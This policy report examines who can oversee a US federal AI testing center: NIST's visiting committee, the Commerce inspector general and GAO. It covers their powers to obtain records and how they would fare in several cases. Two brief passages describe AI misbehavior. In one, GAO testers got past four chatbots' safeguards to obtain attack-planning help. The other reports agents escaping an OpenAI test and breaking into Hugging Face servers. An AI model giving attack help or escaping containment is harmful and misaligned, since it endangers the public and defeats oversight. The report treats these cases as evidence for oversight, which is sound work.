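The evaluators who wrote the database report also did not compare successive drafts of any NIST finding or ask whether a company had influenced one. Their report shows that the office can examine a technical program in detail, but not how well it would detect industry capture.

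### How the office chooses its subjects

Congress makes many of the choices about what the inspector general examines. Of the 23 projects in the office's 2026 plan, 11 are mandatory because a law, a regulation or special funding requires them. To choose the other 12, the office considers the risks in each program, tips to its hotline, GAO's list of high-risk programs, and requests from Congress or the Commerce Department.

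NIST's semiconductor program attracts the most attention because of its size. NIST has $50 billion to award directly, 5,000 times the center's annual budget, and can also offer up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. Congress gave the inspector general's office $5 million a year from 2022 to 2026, half the center's annual budget, to oversee this spending.

The first of the required semiconductor audits, published in 2026, found that NIST had adequately checked whether companies were eligible. It also identified risks: NIST had awarded nearly all of the announced money within ten weeks, and four companies had submitted similarly worded letters of support.

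The office warned in 2025 that most semiconductor money goes through a type of agreement exempt from many procurement rules, which could limit transparency and make accountability inconsistent. A similar concern applies to the center's testing agreements, because they are not ordinary purchases either.

The office's work on NIST's manufacturing programs involves smaller sums but is more relevant to the AI testing center. NIST helps fund 51 centers that advise manufacturers. In 2023 the office reported that the centers it reviewed had not told NIST about possible conflicts of interest, although their awards required it. It also identified almost $6.9 million that NIST could put to better use.

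In 2024 the inspector general found that NIST had published unreliable figures on the program's economic benefits. NIST removed some of them from its website but left others in circulation, and 86 members of the House later cited figures of this kind as "indisputable" in a letter of support. An audit of the center could use the same approach to check outside partners' disclosures and the performance figures NIST gives Congress.

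The inspector general's office lists NIST's buildings among the top challenges because of their cost and the danger to staff. A steam line explosion closed the Maryland campus for three days in 2020. The office cited the visiting committee's 2022 annual report as one of its sources on the buildings' condition. If the committee raised a concern about the center, the office could take it up in the same way.

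The center's small budget does not fully explain why the inspector general has not examined it. In 2023, the cybersecurity agency provided nearly $3.8 million for the vulnerability database, about half of the database's funding, so the whole database cost less than $8 million that year, compared with $10 million for the center in 2026. But anyone could count the database's backlog, and its users had publicly asked for an investigation. The center publishes little and has few outside users, so there is less to prompt a complaint.

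### The request about Nvidia

On 2 December 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Duane Townsend, who runs the office, to investigate possible conflicts of interest involving the AI chip company Nvidia.

The allegations concern Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his former investment firm, Cantor Fitzgerald. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) set them out in a letter to the firm on 17 November. Lutnick ran the firm until he joined the government in February 2025 and then transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. The firm reportedly held Nvidia shares worth more than $1.3 billion at that time, and it has since sold about half of its holding.

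The letter cites press reports that Lutnick opposed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and may have passed some on to China. It asks whether he did so to protect his family's money, but offers no direct evidence of that motive.

The administration had given a different account the day before. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had inspected the company in June 2025, before Justice took over the criminal case. They credited Lutnick's department with "excellent work". They did not address Cantor Fitzgerald's shares or explain why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

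Lofgren asked the office to widen a recently announced evaluation of how the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, oversees advanced chips. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) lists her questions, which include whether:

- Lutnick ordered a senior official to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf;
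- he gave Cantor Fitzgerald information that was not public;
- the firm's financial interests, or those of President Trump's family, influenced the department's decisions about Nvidia;
- the department tracks the investments of employees who make decisions about export controls.

The office does not appear to have answered publicly by 5 December. It had already received at least two similar requests. *Warren, Dean, Democrats Urge Commerce Department Watchdog to Investigate Lutnick Family's Conflicts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) describes one about AI data centers. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) sent another in February 2026 about President Trump's financial interests and his approval of chip exports to the United Arab Emirates.

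A month after the February letter, the office's work plan included an evaluation of chip exports to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The stated aim was to check whether the export control agency had adequate oversight measures. The plan contains no explanation of what prompted the evaluation and no mention of anyone's finances. Lofgren probably had this evaluation in mind, and granting her request would turn a review of procedures into an inquiry about the Secretary and the President.

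Even if the office agreed, it could take a long time to report. In July 2024 it announced an audit of export controls on China, and it published a redacted report in June 2026. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) found that the bureau had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls.

Lofgren's request is about export controls, not AI testing, and Nvidia has no announced testing agreement with the center. An inquiry could involve the center if it expanded to other export decisions, such as the controls that Commerce briefly placed on Anthropic's models in 2026, because the center's researchers had tested those models' safeguards. Her question about tracking investments covers only officials who work on export controls, but the office could ask the same about the people who test AI models.

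## The Government Accountability Office: its powers and its work on federal AI

GAO, Congress's audit agency, has about 3,000 staff and a right to see records at almost every federal agency. It could therefore examine the National Security Agency's or the Energy Department's files on one of the center's tests, while the Commerce Department's inspector general can only ask those agencies for help. But GAO has much less power over private companies than the inspector general does, which is an important limit when reviewing the center.

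### How a review begins

Under section 717 of title 31 of the US Code, the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, must evaluate a federal program when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction over the program asks, and may also choose to evaluate one without a request. The center is a government program that spends public money, so GAO can review it even though the center has no founding statute.

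Congress asks for more work than GAO can do. GAO's published protocols rank the requests in this order:

1. Mandates, which are instructions in a law or in a committee's report on a bill.
2. Requests from party leaders in Congress and from the leaders of committees and subcommittees.
3. Requests from individual members, which GAO seldom has the staff to take on.

In the second group, GAO gives equal priority to a committee's chair and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). That is unusual in Congress, where the majority controls hearings and subpoenas.

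In August 2026, for example, Representative Bennie Thompson, the ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee, and several other Democrats asked GAO to examine staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the agency's workforce, had quit or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. The members wanted to know whether the agency could still protect critical infrastructure, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. A GAO spokesperson told Greig that GAO had received the letter and was still deciding whether and when to do the review.

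Thompson's position puts the letter in the second group, so there is a fair chance that GAO will accept it. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, could send GAO a similar letter about the center.

GAO starts relatively few reviews on its own authority. One of them produced GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an inventory of the AI rules that apply to federal agencies. The Comptroller General could likewise open a review of the center without a request from Congress.

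### From acceptance to recommendations

After GAO accepts a request, staff may not be available for months. GAO also checks whether an inspector general is already working on the subject. It then writes to the agency to explain what it plans to examine and holds an opening meeting.

GAO analysts first decide what evidence would answer the question and whether they can get it. They then collect records, interview officials and sometimes send out a survey. They go over the facts with the agency under review before finishing the draft, and the agency usually has up to 30 days to comment on it. GAO prints or summarizes the comments in the final report. A member of Congress who requested the work can ask GAO to delay publishing the final report for up to 30 days.

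The time GAO takes varies a lot. The 2025 inventory, which mostly required GAO to read laws and orders, took ten months. A more demanding review of a Pentagon AI office took 25 months.

Many GAO reports end with recommendations. Section 720 of title 31 gives the head of the agency 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. GAO lists each recommendation on its website and marks it "open" until the agency carries it out or GAO closes it for another reason. Agencies usually carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, though the rate for recommendations on AI has been much lower so far.

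GAO would have one advantage over the inspector general in choosing a standard for judging the center, because GAO writes the internal control standards that federal agencies must follow by law. These require managers to assign responsibilities clearly and document how they deal with risks. If the center had no written procedure for handling a developer's comments on a draft report, GAO could criticize it under these standards without relying on a law about AI testing.

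### How GAO obtains an agency's records

Section 716 of title 31 gives GAO a right to the agency records it needs for its work. Agencies must also give GAO information about their duties, activities, organization and finances. At the center, GAO's right to records would cover the same files that the inspector general can read.

If an agency stalls, GAO must take several steps before it can sue. Suppose NIST withheld from GAO the center's draft report on a model built by Alder, the hypothetical developer, and GAO sent a formal demand on 1 March.

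| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | GAO writes to the Secretary of Commerce, citing its legal authority and its reason for wanting the draft |
| 21 March | The Secretary's time to respond runs out. A refusal must describe the record and give the reason for withholding it |
| 22 March | GAO can report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the Secretary and Congress |
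| 11 April | The last day on which the President or the budget director can block a lawsuit by signing a certificate |
| 12 April | GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish anyone who disobeys its order |

Six weeks is quick, but the lawsuit could take years. GAO and agencies nearly always settle such disputes by negotiation. Formally reporting a refusal is probably a more useful threat than suing, because it puts the dispute before Congress within weeks and takes GAO almost no effort.

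GAO can sue only for records, so it cannot force an official to give an interview. During work on the 2025 inventory, officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's staff. The science office sent written comments, but OMB did not respond to the draft report.

GAO must keep an agency's records at the same level of confidentiality required of the agency, but section 716 does not authorize it to withhold information from Congress. If GAO took a copy of Alder's technical description, a congressional committee could ask GAO for it. GAO can lower this risk by reading the most sensitive files at NIST and taking away only notes.

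### When the government can block a lawsuit

GAO cannot sue for a record in any of these cases:

- The record concerns activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO.
- The President or the budget director certifies that the Freedom of Information Act would let the agency withhold the record as an internal deliberation or a law enforcement file, and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to impair the government's operations substantially. They have to make this decision themselves and cannot delegate it.

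The first exception could matter when the National Security Agency takes part in a test. The President designates which activities count as foreign intelligence, so the exception could cover an evaluation of an American company's model, even though that is not obviously foreign intelligence. An agency could argue that its methods for testing a model's hacking skills reveal how it spies on other countries.

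The second exception should not affect the center's agreements, because the CRADA statute does not mention GAO.

The third is the most serious obstacle to a review of capture, since a draft report is a classic example of internal deliberation. The administration could certify that officials would stop writing frankly if GAO read their drafts. It would also have to claim that disclosure could substantially harm the government's operations, which would be hard to believe if the drafts showed only that one sentence about a model's safeguards had been softened. But the statute does not provide for court review of the certificate, and a judge might be reluctant to second-guess it.

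The developer's side of the correspondence would be harder to protect. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for internal deliberations did not cover papers that Indian tribes had sent the Interior Department to argue for their own share of scarce water. Alder's comments on the center's draft look similar, because Alder would be arguing for its own interests. The center might also have weakened its claim that the draft was internal by showing it to Alder.

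Trade secrets are not on the list of exceptions, so neither the President nor the budget director can base a certificate on a developer's wish for commercial secrecy.

### Walker v. Cheney and the 2017 law

GAO's best-known attempt to enforce its rights failed. In 2001 President George W. Bush put Vice President Dick Cheney in charge of a group that wrote a national energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO to find out which outsiders the group had met. Their concern, much like the one about the center, was that companies had shaped a government document in private.

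Cheney's office refused to provide the records. GAO narrowed its request to details such as who attended the meetings, when and where they met, and what the work cost. Bush could have tried to block a lawsuit with a certificate, but the administration instead argued that GAO had no right to the information. David Walker, then Comptroller General, sued in February 2002.

Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. The Constitution lets federal courts hear a case only if the person who brings it has suffered a concrete injury. Bates found that Walker had suffered no such injury himself. Walker was acting for Congress, but neither house had voted to support the lawsuit and no committee had issued a subpoena for the records. Walker did not appeal.

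Congress responded by passing the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which President Trump signed in his second week in office. The act authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain agency records, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to treat this authority as continuing until Congress repeals it. After the act, a judge could no longer object that Congress had never backed GAO's right to sue.

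The new law may not be enough, because Congress cannot waive a constitutional requirement. A court could still decide that the injury belongs to Congress, which would have to sue for itself. GAO can cite a 2020 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that a House committee suffered a real injury when a former White House lawyer ignored its subpoena. GAO works for Congress and now has a statute that supports its right to sue, so its position is better than Walker's was. But GAO does not appear to have tested the law by suing again for an agency's records.

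In a dispute over the center, the safest course would be for a committee to request the review and back GAO's demand with its own subpoena. That would largely answer Bates's objection but would need the chair's support. A ranking member's letter is enough to start a review but would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

### Why GAO can read a contractor's books but not a developer's

GAO can subpoena a private company's record only if it already has a right to that record "by law or by agreement". The right usually comes from a contract. Procurement law requires most negotiated federal contracts above a certain size to include an audit clause. The clause lets GAO examine the contractor's records directly related to the contract, generally until three years after final payment, and interview the contractor's employees about the contract.

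Congress wrote these rules to protect public money. If the government pays a company $20 million to build software, it needs to check how the company spent the money. A developer that lets the center test a model receives no federal money for doing so, and a CRADA cannot provide any.

The CRADA statute excludes procurement contracts from its definition of a CRADA, so the audit clause for contractors does not automatically apply to CRADAs. The statute does not require an audit clause either. A testing agreement in the form of a memorandum would probably also lack one, unless the parties chose to include it. The public cannot tell whether any of the center's agreements has an audit clause without seeing the texts.

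The Defense Department often develops prototypes under agreements that are exempt from many procurement rules. Congress generally requires agreements of this kind that provide for payments above $5 million to give GAO access to the company's records. It could require the same of the center's agreements, though it would have to base the requirement on something other than payment.

NIST could also solve the problem without a new law. Its contract with Alder could let GAO examine records of the tests. GAO would then have access "by agreement" and could subpoena the records if Alder later refused. Alder might worry about letting auditors search its servers, so the clause could cover only the logs of tests Alder ran for the center and its messages with the center's staff.

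A developer that sells AI services to the government may already have signed a contract with an audit clause. The clause would help GAO check what the developer charged an agency, but it would not give GAO a right to records of a separate, unpaid test at the center.

GAO can also seek a developer's records indirectly. The Commerce inspector general can subpoena a developer, and the inspector general's files are agency records. GAO could therefore ask to see Alder's logs under section 716, but only if the inspector general had already obtained them for an audit.

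### Who leads GAO

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025. He had chosen Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, to take over as acting head, as the statute provides when the posts of Comptroller General and deputy are both vacant.

To choose a permanent head, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people to the President, who can ask for more names. The President then nominates someone, and the Senate votes. An acting head can serve for a long time, as Dodaro did for almost three years before the Senate confirmed him in 2010.

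The President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a reason listed in the law, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court relied on this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) when it ruled that the Comptroller General is under Congress's control and so cannot carry out the laws.

The rules on vacancies also protect GAO, because the law that lets a President fill many empty posts with temporary officials excludes it by name. President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in one evening, but he has no similar power at GAO. An auditor who offended the White House with a report on the center would be at more risk in the inspector general's office than at GAO. GAO is more vulnerable to Congress, which sets its budget every year and can cut it if the majority dislikes its reports.

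### What GAO has found about federal AI

GAO does not appear to have published a review of the center's dealings with AI developers. Most of its AI work examines how the government uses the technology, and it has covered NIST only peripherally.

#### The 2023 review of AI at major agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 of the government's largest civilian agencies. It compared each agency's inventory of AI uses with federal instructions and checked whether the agencies had met selected requirements in laws and presidential orders. It left out the Defense Department, which GAO had covered in other recent reports.

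Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, of which only about 200 were in operation. NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most. Fifteen of the 20 agencies' inventories had missing or wrong information, and two included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

In one finding, GAO credited Commerce with producing a required plan for technical standards on AI, which NIST had prepared for the department. GAO published the review in December 2023, too early to assess the center.

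GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including two to Commerce. It asked the department to make sure its AI applications followed a 2020 presidential order on trustworthy AI, or to retire those that did not, and to complete its inventory. Commerce agreed to both recommendations. In July 2024 it told GAO that it expected to finish the inventory by the end of September and carry out the other recommendation by the end of December.

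Commerce missed both dates. In July 2025, after 19 months, GAO counted only four of the 35 recommendations as carried out, none of them by Commerce. Agencies had a partial excuse, because President Trump replaced much of President Biden's AI policy in early 2025, but the 2020 order was Trump's own and remained in force. Commerce agreed to complete a list of its own software and missed the deadline by more than nine months, so it could also agree to a recommendation about the center and fail to carry it out on time.

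#### The 2025 inventory of requirements

GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three sets of White House budget office guidance for the 2025 inventory. It found 94 current requirements that applied government-wide or had government-wide effects. The report describes these requirements and makes no recommendations.

Ten of the requirements are for Commerce and the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress told the department to set up. None of the ten is about the center. Five concern NIST's work, such as writing standards and keeping its framework for managing AI risks up to date, and the other five concern the advisory committee.

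The center is also missing from GAO's list of ten groups that advise on or oversee AI in the executive branch, as is NIST's visiting committee. The most likely reason is that GAO looked for current duties in laws, orders and budget office guidance, while the center's mandate came from a statement by the Commerce Secretary. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center further tasks in July 2025, but GAO treated the plan as background and did not search it for requirements.

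Auditors often start by checking whether an agency has done what the law requires. The center has few legal duties, so Congress would have to give GAO a more specific question.

The inventory also lists the National AI Advisory Committee, which the visiting committee's critics might prefer as an adviser on the center. The law requires this committee to bring together people with broad expertise in AI, and its duties include advising on the oversight of AI systems. But it advises the President and a White House office, and it has no more right to the center's files than the visiting committee does.

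#### The November 2026 report on cybersecurity

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) covers how attackers and defenders use AI, what difficulties defenders face, and what policymakers could do. GAO staff reviewed documents and research, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multiday meeting of experts.

The finding most relevant to the center is that no widely accepted criteria exist for measuring how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems. The center tries to measure this by giving models hacking tasks. GAO could count the tasks Alder's model completed, but it would struggle to show that the center had set the wrong tasks, because experts do not agree on the right ones.

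The lack of settled tests also makes capture harder to detect. An outsider can notice when an agency drops a settled test, but if none exists, a developer can argue that a test on which its model did badly was a poor measure, and the developer may be right.

GAO offered 16 policy options, including expanding the environments in which people test AI. Policy options are suggestions that GAO does not formally endorse. Agencies do not have to respond to them, and GAO does not track them the way it tracks recommendations. The report's summary does not mention the center.

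#### GAO's own tests of AI products

GAO has also tested developers' products itself. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help with planning attacks. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, that all four gave information that experts and other checks showed to be feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The products' safeguards reacted in every case, but GAO's staff got around them. The information was not new, but the products helped by assembling it quickly.

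OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make these products, and they are four of the five developers with announced testing agreements. GAO did not need a power of access or anyone's consent because it used products that were already on sale. Unlike the center, GAO sees only what customers see, but a developer cannot easily keep it out.

According to Anthropic, the center viewed the company's safeguards favorably. GAO's result is compatible with that view, because the center's view concerned protection against hacking in newer models, while GAO asked about physical attacks. A committee that suspected the center of being too lenient with developers could ask GAO to test the same released models and compare the results.

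#### Other reviews

GAO's other recent AI reviews follow the pattern of the 2023 report. In one, GAO looked closely at 13 AI purchases by four agencies and made four recommendations. In another, it studied generative AI at 12 agencies and the problems they most often reported. In a third, it compared the White House budget office's guidance with privacy risks that experts had identified, and made two recommendations to that office. The center has fallen outside this work, perhaps because it neither buys nor uses a developer's model in the ordinary sense when it tests one.

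GAO has examined NIST's relations with industry at least once, in an audit of NIST's measurement services that began in July 2016, according to Executive Gov. GAO looked at how NIST finds out what companies need, and recommended regular reviews to check that the services met those needs. The audit examined whether NIST listened to industry enough, while a review of capture at the center would have to examine whether NIST listened too much.

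### What GAO established about one small office

A report from October 2026 is the best guide to what GAO could learn about the center. It covers "Responsible AI", the Defense Department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A small division of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the effort.

The review began with a Senate committee's report on a defense bill, according to GAO's report on the program, *Artificial Intelligence*. That origin made the review a mandate, which put it in GAO's top priority group. The work ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

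GAO's staff read the department's plans and interviewed officials. They also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, and asked each about one AI project. This produced several findings:

- The division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, gives the same figures. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization.
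- The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It had no charter to say who was responsible for what or how often it should meet.
- The department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan by April 2026.
- Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after it went into use, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

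Taken together, these facts show that the program lacked the people to do its job. The department had not compiled them for the public. Officials from four parts of the department also told GAO about problems that arose when the meetings weren't being held, which they could have handled better with help from the other parts.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Both were still open in late October, which is unsurprising so soon after the report.

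The same approach would work well at the center. GAO could compare the number of positions with the number filled, and the tests the center agreed to run with the tests it finished. It could check whether the center has a written rule on who may change a draft after a developer comments. It could ask what happened to the staff and their work each time the director changed.

The survey answers are weaker evidence. GAO warned that ten projects could not represent the whole department, which had reported 378. It also relied on officials to describe their own projects. In one answer, the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny. Congress can learn from this that the Air Force sees a problem with its suppliers, but not what any supplier held back.

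A second GAO review of the Pentagon is closer to the center's situation, because it covers an office that checks companies' products. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of new weapons. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered changes that led to large staff cuts, including among the people who assess individual weapons. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortages continued. An understaffed testing office has to rely more on what manufacturers tell it, so a staffing review can reveal conditions that make capture likely even if it finds no example of capture.

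Neither Pentagon review was designed to determine whether a company had changed an official finding. If Congress asked GAO whether the center had enough staff and money, GAO would probably produce a similar report. To learn about developers' influence, a congressional committee would have to ask about it directly. It could, for instance, ask GAO to compare drafts with published reports in a sample of tests and find the reason for each important change.

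GAO's pace also limits its oversight. While GAO worked on the Responsible AI review, the center changed its name twice and its director several times, and developers replaced the models the center had tested in 2024. A committee that wants findings sooner can ask GAO for a briefing during a review, as committees often do.

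## How far each check reaches in four cases

None of the three bodies appears to have published a review of the center's dealings with developers, so their powers are easiest to judge against particular cases. Two of the four cases here happened in 2026. The other two are invented to illustrate influence that outsiders would probably never see. The questions in each case are who would find out, who could get the records, who could publish what they contain, and who could make the center change course.

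### Case 1: the halt in public test reports

Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed his executive order on AI testing. Unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinated cybersecurity policy. The sources expected the center to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal article.

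Five weeks earlier, the administration had been expanding the center's work through May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave the center access to more models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Shortly after the agreements, the center lost permission to tell the public about those models.

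The last evaluation the center published before the pause covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimates that the model was about eight months behind the best available. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) dates its publication to 1 May. The evaluation was still at the top of NIST's list of the center's updates in early June.

The pause has not been complete. NIST's current web page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in June. Either the center finished that assessment before the instruction took effect, or it later had permission to publish. The center also asked for public comments on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice dated 24 November. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone attempting a difficult task, such as making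 a weapon. The draft covers how to test models, not how any company's model performed.

An older gap in the center's published reports matters more to anyone worried about capture. NIST's list includes two tests from late 2024, in which the center and its British counterpart examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. No later item on the list is clearly a report on an American developer's model, so by June 2026 the center had apparently gone about 18 months without publishing one.

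#### The security reason and the objections

The pause was for national security reasons. According to the Journal, officials increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help with either could show an attacker what to try. But the main result of the DeepSeek evaluation is a comparison of general skill, and anyone can download that model and test it. The center could have held back dangerous details and published the rest.

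The timing also weakens the explanation. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the executive order. The White House finalized the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but the center had not resumed publishing its research when ABC News reported on it in November. Some of the order's other tasks may have taken longer, but no official appears to have explained what would end the pause.

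Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and only copied the Commerce Secretary, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

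Some administration officials complained instead that the order gave a new group of agencies work that the testing center was already doing, according to Gizmodo. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether one member of that group, the shrunken Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was fit for the job. The agency had lost nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

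Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) makes a comparison that also applies to the center, although the nonprofit was suing for the testing framework, not test reports. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. If a company and its reviewers can explain a real attack in public, a general ban on publishing government test results is hard to justify.

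#### What the three bodies could do about it

A newspaper exposed the halt before any of the three bodies did. The visiting committee met a week later but held no session on AI. Its members could have asked NIST who ordered the halt and on what authority. They still could, but NIST would not have to answer.

The inspector general could obtain any finished reports the center had withheld, and the instruction itself if it reached the Commerce Department in writing. If Cairncross gave the instruction by telephone, auditors would have to interview the staff who took the call. GAO could read the same files and ask Cairncross's old office for its side of the exchange.

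Either body could publish how many reports the center had withheld, and for how long, without revealing their contents. They could measure the shortfall against the four reports that NIST projected for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Neither appears to have begun such a review.

None of the three could order the center to start publishing again. The White House could lift the pause at any time. The Commerce Secretary has legal authority over NIST and could probably lift it too, but would risk a quarrel with the White House.

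There is no sign that a developer asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before the story broke. Even so, the halt protects any developer whose model did badly.

### Case 2: the move toward the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

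According to a senior Commerce official cited in the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the arrangement began around April, which would explain how Cairncross could tell the center in June to stop publishing.

The ABC News account of 8 November is less definite. Two former government officials told Garance Burke of the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The two accounts are compatible if the closer supervision began informally. Neither shows that the administration has moved the center itself out of NIST.

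DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* on 23 November that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would temporarily take over the cyber office. Trump had also made Clayton his "AI czar", responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. Officials who expected to report to Cairncross might therefore report to the head of US intelligence instead.

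#### The arguments for and against

People who favor the change told ABC News that it could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, both of which the center could use. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* noted that the White House was emphasizing the center's role in evaluating advanced models when Chris Fall resigned in July. If officials are to make decisions about a model before its release, they need the testers' findings quickly.

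Critics fear political interference as well as deference to the industry, because the center's work bears on decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Burke that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do the work.

The White House also seeks the companies' cooperation on other matters. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did. A White House official who needs a developer's cooperation on such a request has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer with a bad test result. There is no evidence that anyone has traded leniency in testing for cooperation, but putting the same people in charge of testing and these requests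 would make that easier.

#### What happens to each check

The effect depends on how much actually moves.

| Arrangement | Visiting committee | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stay at NIST but take informal direction from the White House | Can still review the center, though NIST may be unable to explain decisions made elsewhere | Keeps its right to Commerce's files, including messages from the White House, but has no right to the White House's own files | Keeps its right to NIST's files; the administration may resist giving it the White House's |
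| Commerce lends three officials to the White House | Can still review the center, but may lose its best-informed speakers | Can read the files they left behind; its authority over their new work is open to dispute | As above, with more of the important records at the White House |
| The center leaves NIST for the White House | Has no remit over the center's new work | Largely loses oversight of new work, but can read any records that stay at Commerce | Can still review the program, but may have to fight for most of the records |

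If the center left NIST, another panel could take over some of the visiting committee's advisory role. The White House told ABC News that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. But that council advises the President and would have no legal right to the center's files either.

Neither the science office nor the cyber office has its own inspector general, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could only ask them for information. Even under an informal arrangement, the inspector general might see only part of the record. For example, NIST's files might show that a manager withdrew a draft after a meeting at the White House, while the only notes of that meeting are in the White House.

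GAO has a better claim to records from the two White House offices. The law lets it seek records from any "department, agency, or instrumentality" of the government, and Congress created both offices by statute. GAO has also reviewed the work of both. In 2024, for example, it examined the cyber director's national cybersecurity strategy.

Protect Democracy argues that the two offices are also agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The science office has its own rules for FOIA requests, and the cyber office proposed similar rules in March 2026. A federal appeals court ruled in *Soucie v. David* (1971) that the science office's predecessor was an agency because it did more than advise the President. FOIA and GAO's statute are separate laws, but it would be awkward for an office that accepts FOIA requests from the public to argue that GAO has no right to request information.

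GAO's claim to records is weaker when an official acts as a personal adviser to the President. Kratsios is both director of the science office and an assistant to the President. GAO could seek a memo he wrote, as director, to the center's staff about a test. But if he wrote to Trump about the same test in his role as assistant, the White House could argue that the memo was confidential advice.

Because Clayton, the intelligence chief, supervises the testers, the President might find it easier to defend designating their work as foreign intelligence. That designation would stop GAO from suing for the records.

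In a related dispute, the White House cyber office declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy says the framework is not classified. GAO has a stronger legal right to records than a nonprofit does, but would be dealing with the same office.

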